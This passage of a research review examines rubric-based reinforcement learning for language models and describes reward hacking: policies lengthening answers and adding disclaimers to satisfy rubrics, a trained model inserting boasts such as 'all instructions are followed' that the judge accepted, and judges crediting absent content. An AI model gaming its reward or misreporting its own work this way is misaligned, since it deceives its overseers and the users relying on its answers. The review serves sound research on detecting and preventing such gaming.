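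However, the second comparison, described as "rubric-free", still gave the judges a short general rubric. Their instructions listed five qualities, including conciseness, and specified that a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the habit that training had produced. A judge without such an instruction might have preferred the longer answers, as AlpacaEval's judges tend to do.

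The preference for the untrained model was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts. Among prompts on which both sets of judges had a majority choice, the rubric-free judges chose the untrained model 57 percent of the time on HealthBench and 82 percent of the time on RubricHub. The trained policy's answers were 1.7 times as long as the untrained model's on HealthBench prompts and 2.8 times as long on RubricHub prompts.

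The four runs allow a rough division of the blame. In GPT-5.4's rubric-free ratings, training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With gpt-oss-120b, the losses were 0.95 and 0.31, so the better judge removed 58 percent of the loss in medicine and 81 percent in science. The remaining loss is an upper limit on the rubric's share, because gpt-oss-120b also gave some undeserved credit. On these figures, the weak judge did more harm than the rubric, but fixing the judge would still leave a policy that loses to its starting point. The best run, in science, won only 37.6 percent of rubric-free comparisons.

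### A reward for saying more

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the remaining loss comes from what rubrics measure. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, disclaimer or heading, while absence criteria require it to be free of something, such as errors or invented details. Presence criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 percent, with the rest unclassified. A response that met every presence criterion and failed every absence criterion would earn about 90 percent of the points.

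| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors (absence) | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
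| Avoids something unwanted (absence) | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest gain came from disclaimers, which a policy can easily add to almost any medical answer. Presence criteria overall rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while absence criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

The imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant thing a policy might add. HealthBench's physician-written criteria are more balanced, though presence criteria still carry 76.1 percent of the weight.

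Such rubrics do check some facts. Half their weight is on criteria that require a specific fact, and a response that gets that fact wrong should fail the criterion. The rubric doesn't check the response's other claims, and longer responses make more of them. Between checkpoints, responses to the same prompt that met more presence criteria also tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong had almost no relationship with presence criteria (−0.01).

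So the policy doesn't seem to have become less reliable sentence by sentence. Its rating for factual correctness is lower partly because the scale counts errors. One or two minor errors earn a 5, and three or four earn a 3. If an answer with one error becomes 2.8 times as long at the same error rate, it will contain about three and drop from 5 to 3. A reader who must act on the advice may well care about the number of errors, but the remedy would then be to shorten the answers rather than to improve the policy's knowledge.

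Length is also the easiest part of the problem to control, but Mahmoud and colleagues set only a 2,000-token limit. Goel and colleagues enforced a word limit and found that experts preferred the trained model's plans. The studies differ in too many ways to credit the word limit alone, but a run with gpt-oss-120b and a length penalty would be an obvious test of how much loss remains.

The evidence has other limits. Each configuration ran once, so the gaps between runs may partly reflect chance. The link between presence criteria and longer answers is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues leave changing the weights or adding negative criteria to future experiments. No people compared the answers. The developer of the "untrained" model had already instruction-tuned it to write the kind of answer users like. Rubric training could easily spoil those habits, but a raw base model has few of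 them to begin with. When Zhang and colleagues trained a raw base model, even their unrefined rubrics sharply raised its model-judged win rate.

### Adding criteria against known tricks

If the rubric omits a fault, the simplest fix is to add a criterion for it. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, did this while training Llama 4 Maverick, a large Meta model, to follow complex instructions. In early runs, the model added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge accepted them. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric. One requires the response to be clean, without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires it to be complete, without a cut-off last sentence.

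These criteria affect the reward more than they would in a weighted average, because a response earns 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. A single boast therefore reduces the reward to 0. In the checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues, a response could fail the universal criterion and still keep about four-fifths of its score.

He et al. report that the new criteria fully solved the problem, but they give only examples and don't count how often the boasts appeared before and after. They also improved the judge, which makes the effect of the criteria harder to isolate. Human graders marked responses criterion by criterion, and the researchers trained another copy of Llama 4 Maverick to reproduce those verdicts. Its agreement with people, measured by F1, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

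With both repairs, the share of responses that met every criterion on He and colleagues' own benchmark rose from 51.4 to 58.1 percent, with o3-mini as the judge. The score on IFEval, which a program grades, barely changed (89.9 to 90.0). The 58.1 percent came from an all-or-nothing reward, while rewarding the fraction of criteria met gave 53.6. He and colleagues report 55.7 for a mixture of the two rewards, but the three category scores behind that figure average 52.8. The all-or-nothing reward also has the advantage of matching how the benchmark scores responses.

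Such criteria can only ban tricks that someone has already seen. That may be enough to stop self-praise, which appears in many experiments, but not the open-ended range of errors and irrelevant details that a medical answer might contain.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method meant to find the tricks in advance. It starts with an ordinary generated rubric and has a language model attack it by writing a bad response that earns full marks. In one example, the response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the capital.

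A separate judge must confirm that the defect is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad response now loses points and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without a change. The final rubrics are only slightly longer than the first ones (4.66 criteria compared with 4.36 on one benchmark), so the process mostly refines existing criteria instead of adding new ones.

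Rubrics repaired in this way averaged 77.1 percent accuracy across nine test sets at identifying the preferred answer in a pair, with ties counted as half correct. Accuracy was 70.1 percent for the original rubrics and 74.0 percent for rubrics from the refinement method of Zhang and colleagues. It fell from 77.1 to 71.7 percent when the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, and to 72.8 percent when it wrote responses without trying to make them bad.

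Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 WildChat prompts. RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, with GPT-4.1 as the judge for all 15. The table shows the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

| Policy | Untrained | Original rubrics | Best other method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
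| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

The improvement over the original rubrics is clear for the smallest policy and slight for the strongest. The lead over the best other method is at most 1.5 points. These starting models were also instruction-tuned, yet rubric training improved their rubric-free win rates, so the loss that Mahmoud and colleagues found isn't inevitable.

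The experiment gives little evidence about plateaus, though. Yang, Zhang and colleagues publish scores for finished policies but no comparison of reward and quality during training, and they call their evidence on reward hacking indirect. Repairing a rubric might raise peak quality, delay the peak or do neither. In addition, the attacker is a language model guessing what a policy might do, and Gunjal and colleagues had found that such guesses made poor pitfall criteria. Checking each guess against an actual response should help, but a policy that writes hundreds of thousands of answers will search more widely than seven rounds of attack.

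### Asking for evidence

Another fix is to keep the criteria unchanged and require the judge to show what it is giving credit for. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

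To see how common such credit is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that the training judge had graded as correct. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that met a given criterion and left the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0 percent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 93.1 percent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0 percent. GPT-4o-mini therefore withdrew credit in only 18.0 percent of cases when the content that met the criterion was removed, compared with 6.9 percent when general statements were removed.

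The test isolates judge error better than a comparison between two judges, because the correct verdict is known once the required content is removed. But if GPT-5.5 sometimes left a trace of that content when editing, some of the credit the judge still gave was deserved.

MetaRubric, the system built on this finding, has the judge give three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three, so a confident verdict of "satisfied" is worth nothing if the content is missing. Two further terms apply to the whole response:

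reward = min(rubric score, U) × (1 + Q) / 2

U measures how well the evidence supports the response's claims overall, and Q is the lowest of the response's scores for relevance, coherence and concision. With a rubric score of 0.8, a U of 0.9 and a Q of 0.4, the reward is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. These terms penalize the unsupported claims and padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but the penalty for padding can't cut the reward by more than half.

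Fan and Yoon add a reward that doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts. A small model reads only the response and answers multiple-choice questions about the case, and the policy earns points when the answers are right. They also revise the wording and weights of the criteria after each stage of training, in response to the policy's mistakes.

The full system beat ordinary GRPO on every benchmark tested. On PubMedQA, where yes, no or maybe answers can be scored without a judge, Qwen3-4B rose from 72.4 to 78.4 percent. But much of that gain is possible without changing the rubric or judge. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, reached 76.6 percent on PubMedQA and did slightly better than MetaRubric on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard (13.3 versus 13.0).

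The table shows what the evidence checks contribute by comparing the full system with versions that have parts removed. It covers HealthBench-Hard and MMOral-OPG, a test on dental X-rays, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The four scores in the third and fourth rows come from subtracting the published score drops from the full system's scores.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter models | HealthBench-Hard, accuracy | MMOral-OPG |
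|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| Evidence checks, fixed rubric | 9.9 | 22.0 |
| Changing rubric, no evidence checks | 11.8 | 23.8 |
| Both | 13.0 | 26.4 |
| New run with the final rubric, kept fixed | 9.0 | 21.8 |

With a fixed rubric, the evidence checks did no better than ordinary GRPO, even with the additional question-answering reward. They helped only when the criteria also changed during training. The final rubric contained every accepted revision, but it helped little when a policy trained on it from the start. Fan and Yoon suggest that a revision helps because it addresses the mistakes a policy is making at the time. Each result comes from a single run. Every version in the ablation kept the penalty for padding, so the penalty's effect was not measured.

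## Does changing the criteria during training help?

If Fan and Yoon are right that a revised criterion helps because it addresses the policy's current mistakes, a criterion's timing matters as well as its content. Other groups have added criteria during training, hidden some at random, replaced those that every response meets, or let a language model redesign the whole reward.

A method can produce a higher score at the end of training by raising the policy's peak quality or by only slowing the decline after the peak. Slowing the decline is much less useful, because a developer who saves checkpoints can return to the best one.

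### Adding criteria as the answers change

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with human-written rubrics and extends them at every training step. In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention it and get full marks, although one also digresses into how calcium carbonate dissolves in acid.

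Before each update, the current policy and a control model each generate eight responses. The control is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares one response from each, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. It is instructed to base every criterion on something in one of the two responses and to look for what separates helpful responses from those that exploit the grading. Removing duplicates after eight such comparisons leaves about eight new criteria. The training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, then grades the policy's responses on both the old and new criteria.

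Rezaei and colleagues support this with a bound. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, and the rubric contains only some of them. If g is the direction of the update under the true reward and g′ the direction under the rubric, then

‖g − g′‖ ≤ S × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where S measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. But the argument assumes that the judge grades correctly and that the new criterion really is one of those that matter. An irrelevant criterion would add an error of its own.

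They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,500 everyday prompts and, separately, on 1,864 expert questions in science and mathematics. The table's first four rows come from the everyday prompts and the last three from the expert questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the rubric scores, using only the human-written criteria. The "general criterion" is the universal one that Viswanathan and colleagues added to their checklists.

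| Measure | Untrained | Human rubrics | Human rubrics plus general criterion | New criteria, untrained control | New criteria, previous-step control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score, everyday prompts | 55.4 | 61.0 | 59.4 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 30.0 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.3 | 31.5 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 50.0 | 52.4 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 56.5 |
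| Rubric score, expert questions | 33.6 | 39.2 | 39.7 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 34.7 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.5 |

The headline gain of up to 8 points over fixed human rubrics is on AlpacaEval, and correcting for length reduces it to 2.4 to 3.5 points. Adding only the general criterion, which is one sentence, gains 2.3 points on the corrected measure, so the constantly updated rubric has little advantage there. On GPQA-Diamond, the gain is three or four of 198 questions. Both rubric scores also rise by about two points, which is more encouraging because the policy improved on the original criteria even though they made up a smaller part of its reward.

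When o3-mini wrote criteria from a single response instead of a pair, the policy scored 48.1 on AlpacaEval and 33.6 on GPQA-Diamond. Rezaei and colleagues take this as evidence that comparison matters. But the single response came from the untrained model, so the criteria weren't based on the current policy's responses, which could also explain the difference. The benchmark results give only one score per method, so they don't show whether the new criteria raised the peak score or the run with fixed rubrics was already past its peak.

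DR Tulu, a research-report writing system released in November 2025, also adds criteria but discards those that stop separating responses. In the version that Tian and colleagues adapted for video scripts, a model reads eight current responses each time a query comes up and writes one to five new criteria. The judge scores the responses on these criteria and on the original rubric, which is kept throughout training. The system then drops any added criterion on which all eight responses tie and keeps up to five of the others, choosing those with the widest spread of scores. A wide spread doesn't make a criterion important, because responses can differ a lot on something trivial.

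Two groups used this method as a baseline in other fields, and both found it slightly worse than fixed prompt-specific rubrics. Tian and colleagues measured 70.4 against 72.0 on scripts. Li and colleagues, who developed EvoRS, measured 59.6 against 60.0 in role-play and 56.2 against 56.5 in writing. Both groups were presenting rival methods, and neither tested research reports, where a new criterion can require a specific fact or source.

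### Hiding criteria at random

Rubric Dropout keeps the criteria as written but excludes some of them from the reward at each training step. It is named after dropout, which switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Yang and colleagues drop about 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three. A policy that opens every response with a tidy list therefore earns points for organization only at some steps. The method needs no extra grading because the judge already grades all the criteria in one call.

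Within a training step, all responses to a prompt must be scored on the same criteria. Suppose that, in the acidosis example, the policy writes the same response twice, with the right dose and the warning but no calculation or remark about severity. If the reward omits the calculation criterion for the first copy, it earns 1.9 of 2.2 points, or 0.86. If the reward omits the warning criterion for the second copy, it earns 1.0 of 2.0 points, or 0.50. GRPO would then push the policy both toward and away from the same text. Yang and colleagues therefore randomly select one set of criteria per prompt and select a new set at the next step.

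They also offer a reason why dropout might discourage shortcuts. Let f be the share of criteria dropped, wⱼ the weight of criterion j, and δⱼ the difference between a response's verdict on that criterion and the group's average verdict. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the response's lead over its group is the sum of all the wⱼδⱼ. Dropout multiplies the average lead by 1 − f, which GRPO's scaling cancels, and it adds noise with

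variance = f(1 − f)(w₁²δ₁² + … + wₖ²δₖ²)

Two responses can each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria that contribute 1 point each. At f = 0.5, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal for being better in several ways. Yang and colleagues call this an intuition, not an established mechanism. The effect is also the same whether the single criterion rewards a shortcut or something that matters, such as the right dose.

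Randomly dropping criteria has less effect when some are near-duplicates. One medical rubric, for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow (a partial dislocation), has three criteria about the upper age limit, one of which requires a section with that title. Dropping each criterion independently with a probability of one half removes all three together only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the whole requirement disappears about half the time.

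The next table gives the reference scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in percent, with the full rubric and with about half the criteria dropped. Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Domain and model | Peak, full rubric | Peak, half dropped | Late, full rubric | Late, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
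| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, dropout raised the late score by 2.0 points in medicine (before rounding) and 7.0 in science. It barely changed the peaks, which makes sense because hiding criteria can't add anything the rubric leaves out. Even with dropout, the science score fell 12 points from its peak. When Yang and colleagues extended these runs to two full passes through the data, dropout kept its lead, so it seems to reduce the decline, not just delay it.

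The medical gains may be partly luck. When Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model with dropout a second time, its late score was 23.1, down from 26.2 in the first run and no better than the 23.2 without dropout. That 3.1-point difference between runs is larger than the medical gain at 8 billion parameters. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

Block Dropout had higher late scores than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of domain and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point lead comes from the same 4-billion-parameter medical setting and is measured against the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs. Averaging both runs of each method reduces that lead to less than a point.

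POW3R does almost the opposite of dropout: it gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current responses. If half the responses meet one criterion and nearly all meet another, the first gets more weight. In Yang and colleagues' medical test, POW3R peaked at 31.0, about the same as the full rubric, but late in training it scored 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the full rubric. They suggest that the criteria on which responses differ may be the ones the policy is learning to game, so extra weight speeds up the gaming. This is plausible, but the evidence is a 1.2-point difference in one run. They also used a simplified version of POW3R, whereas the original smooths its weights over repeated visits to a prompt and balances them within categories of criteria.

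### Replacing criteria that every answer meets

RARE, the method of Tian and colleagues, replaces a criterion only when all eight sampled scripts earn full marks for it. Removing such a saturated criterion loses no information at that step. A criterion that every script fails stays in the rubric because it may describe something the policy still has to learn. GPT-5.4 reads the eight scripts and writes up to three replacements, each worth as many points as the criterion it replaces. The training judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, then rescores the same scripts on the new criteria before the policy update.

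In one case, all eight scripts included the elements the user requested. The replacement criterion was whether the story explained its events. One script kept full marks because its ending accounted for the earlier clues. Another got zero because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

Tian and colleagues compared replacement criteria that reward a desired quality, replacement criteria that penalize a flaw in the current scripts, and a mixture of the two. GPT-5.4 scored the trained models on twelve fixed measures, and the results are averages over four training runs. The untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 63.7 out of 100, and training on fixed prompt-specific rubrics raised that to 72.0. Models trained with replacements that reward desired qualities scored 74.0, those trained with the mixture scored 74.6, and those trained with replacements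 that penalize flaws scored 75.8.

The success of the flaw criteria fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that ordinary rubrics mostly reward a response for what it contains and rarely check for what it should avoid. Gunjal and colleagues had gained nothing from pitfall criteria written in advance, but GPT-5.4 had the advantage of working from the policy's actual mistakes.

Some of the new criteria also became too easy during training. In 80 percent of 3,336 revisions, at least one of the same eight scripts lost points under the new criteria. Some criteria that had lowered a score in the first pass through the data appeared again unchanged in the second. By then, all eight scripts met about a quarter of them. However, the policy mostly kept what it had learned from the old criteria. At the end of training, 90 percent of newly written scripts still earned full marks on the criteria that RARE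 had removed.

One experiment isolates the effect of a revision, using another version of RARE in which all prompts for one type of video share a rubric. At the first revision, Tian and colleagues made two copies of the policy and trained one with the old rubric and the other with the new one for 20 steps, keeping everything else the same. Averaged over three types of video, the copy with the new rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20. This is good evidence that the revision improved training. But the experiment tests only the first revision, and the shared-rubric version gained only 1.1 points overall, compared with 3.8 for prompt-specific replacements. Twenty steps are also too few to show an effect on the peak.

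The gains were smaller outside scripts. In one run per task, training with flaw criteria led to a WritingBench score of 8.34 out of 10, compared with 8.26 for fixed rubrics, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general ability scored by a separate grading model, flaw criteria led to 4.26 out of 5 and fixed rubrics to 4.15.

### Redesigning the whole reward

New criteria may not be enough if the problem is how scores are assigned or combined. In a weighted average, a response with invented statistics can fail the criterion that prohibits them and still score well. A separate penalty can lower its reward much more. In EvoRS, Li and colleagues let GPT-5.4 change the criteria, how the judge scores them and how the scores are combined. Every five training steps, GPT-5.4 reviews recent responses and their rewards, identifies a problem and drafts several new versions of the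 reward. The system rescores the same responses with each draft and adopts the one that best corrects the problem without losing useful distinctions between responses, or keeps the current reward if no draft helps.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on writing and role-play, with Qwen3.5-27B as the training judge. The scores below are averages from GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. CoSER is a role-play benchmark.

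| Reward | WritingBench | CoSER |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed prompt-specific rubrics | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| EvoRS, changing only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS, final reward used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS, full method | 57.0 | 65.7 |

In role-play, a policy trained from the start on EvoRS's final reward did no better than the untrained model, while a policy trained on each successive version of the reward gained almost 5 points. Unless chance explains the difference, the order of the rewards mattered. EvoRS may have removed parts of the reward that the policy needed early in training, but Fan and Yoon saw the same pattern with a final rubric that kept every revision. Together, these results make it more likely that a revision's value depends on when it is introduced.

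Most of the role-play gain also required changes to the scoring, since changing only the criteria gave 61.2. In writing, the full method led fixed rubrics by less than half a point. Li and colleagues had auditors count known reward-hacking patterns without knowing which method had produced each response. In writing, the rate was 7.7 percent for the untrained model, 14.7 percent after training on fixed prompt-specific rubrics and 6.5 percent with EvoRS.

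Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution, Chen and colleagues' system, uses one model to answer prompts and write rubrics. When the responses to a prompt earn nearly equal rewards, the system checks whether the responses themselves are alike. It skips them if they are, but otherwise treats the rubric as the problem and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Once too many groups of responses earn uniformly high rewards, the system switches from training the policy to training the rubric writer, which it rewards for rubrics that widen the gap between the stored responses. It switches back when the rubrics stop improving.

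Widening the gap between two responses' scores doesn't necessarily make the ranking more accurate. The old rubric decides which stored response counts as better, although the system stored the pair because that rubric could barely separate them. If the scores were tied, a tie-breaking rule decides, so the rubric writer may be rewarded for preferring a response picked arbitrarily. Even so, the trained rubrics were better than the strongest rival's at identifying the better answer on RewardBench 2, scoring 49.2 against 46.0.

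With changing rubrics, the policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks with checkable answers. Fixed rubrics written by the same model before training gave 70.1, and the best fixed rubrics gave 71.1. Chen and colleagues tested several parts of their system, but no ablation isolates the effect of changing the rubrics. When the rubrics kept changing but the policy also trained on the near-tied groups, the average fell to 70.8. Much of the gain may therefore come from skipping those groups, since GRPO magnifies the tiny differences within them. A run that skipped them while keeping the rubric fixed would show whether it does.

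A model that revises a rubric using only the latest responses has no record of what earlier revisions achieved. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores an analysis of each response, a summary of each training step and a record of every rubric edit. At each revision, it retrieves recent summaries and similar past cases, then changes the rubric to counter a bad habit or raise the standard, or leaves it as it is. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with its prompt-specific rubrics scored 41.6 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 36.0 on HealthBench, compared with 37.6 and 31.2 when trained with the fixed rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues.

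A single AMARIS rubric shared by all prompts in a field did almost as well, at 41.1 and 35.6. The generic list in *Rubrics as Rewards*, by contrast, did much worse than prompt-specific rubrics, so a general list may be more useful when a model keeps revising it. LLM-as-a-Tutor, another system, changes the prompts instead of the criteria.

### Objections to a moving reward

Rubric Dropout adds no cost, while methods that call a strong model at every step add a great deal. RARE made 7.8 percent more model calls than training on fixed rubrics. Online Rubrics Elicitation needs eight comparisons each time it visits a prompt, or 36,000 for three passes through 1,500 prompts. Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution aims for 12 rubric updates for every 25 policy updates, which increases the total number of updates by about half. A developer could instead spend the money on a better judge, which raised the peak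 in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

Changing the criteria also makes reward curves hard to read. In RARE, scripts that had earned full marks on the old criteria averaged 82 percent on the replacement criteria for flaws, so the recorded reward drops even though the scripts are the same. The developer can no longer tell from the curve whether the policy is improving, although GRPO is unaffected because it compares only responses to the same prompt under the same criteria. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by also recording the reward under the full rubric, and Tian and colleagues by testing every policy on measures that never change.

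The most serious objection is that new criteria reflect the preferences and errors of the model that proposes them. In the carbon dioxide example, Rezaei and colleagues treat the claim that the limewater reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a desirable detail that the original rubric misses. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion for that detail would reward a false claim. A fixed rubric can contain the same mistake, but an expert can check it before training, whereas nobody is likely to read eight new criteria for every prompt at every step.

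Checks by judges or people outside the training loop reduce this risk, and all these studies have some.

| Method | Training judge | Who changes the reward | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | GPT-4.1-mini | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro, public benchmarks |
| Rubric Dropout | GPT-4o-mini | random selection | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| RARE | Qwen3.7-Plus | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5, five students |
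| EvoRS | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 |
| Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution | Qwen3-1.7B | the policy itself | benchmarks with checkable answers |
| AMARIS | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.1 | public benchmarks |

The check matters most for RARE, because GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded the main test. Claude Sonnet 5 compared scripts from 596 requests without being told which method produced each one, and it also preferred the flaw-based version in all three types of video. The students who compared 60 pairs agreed, in the only human comparison among these studies.

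Apart from the Rubric Dropout experiments, these studies mostly compare policies at the end of training. An outside judge can confirm that one final policy is better than another, but the weaker run may have had a checkpoint just as good earlier in training. Some of the gains might therefore shrink if the studies compared each run's best checkpoint instead.
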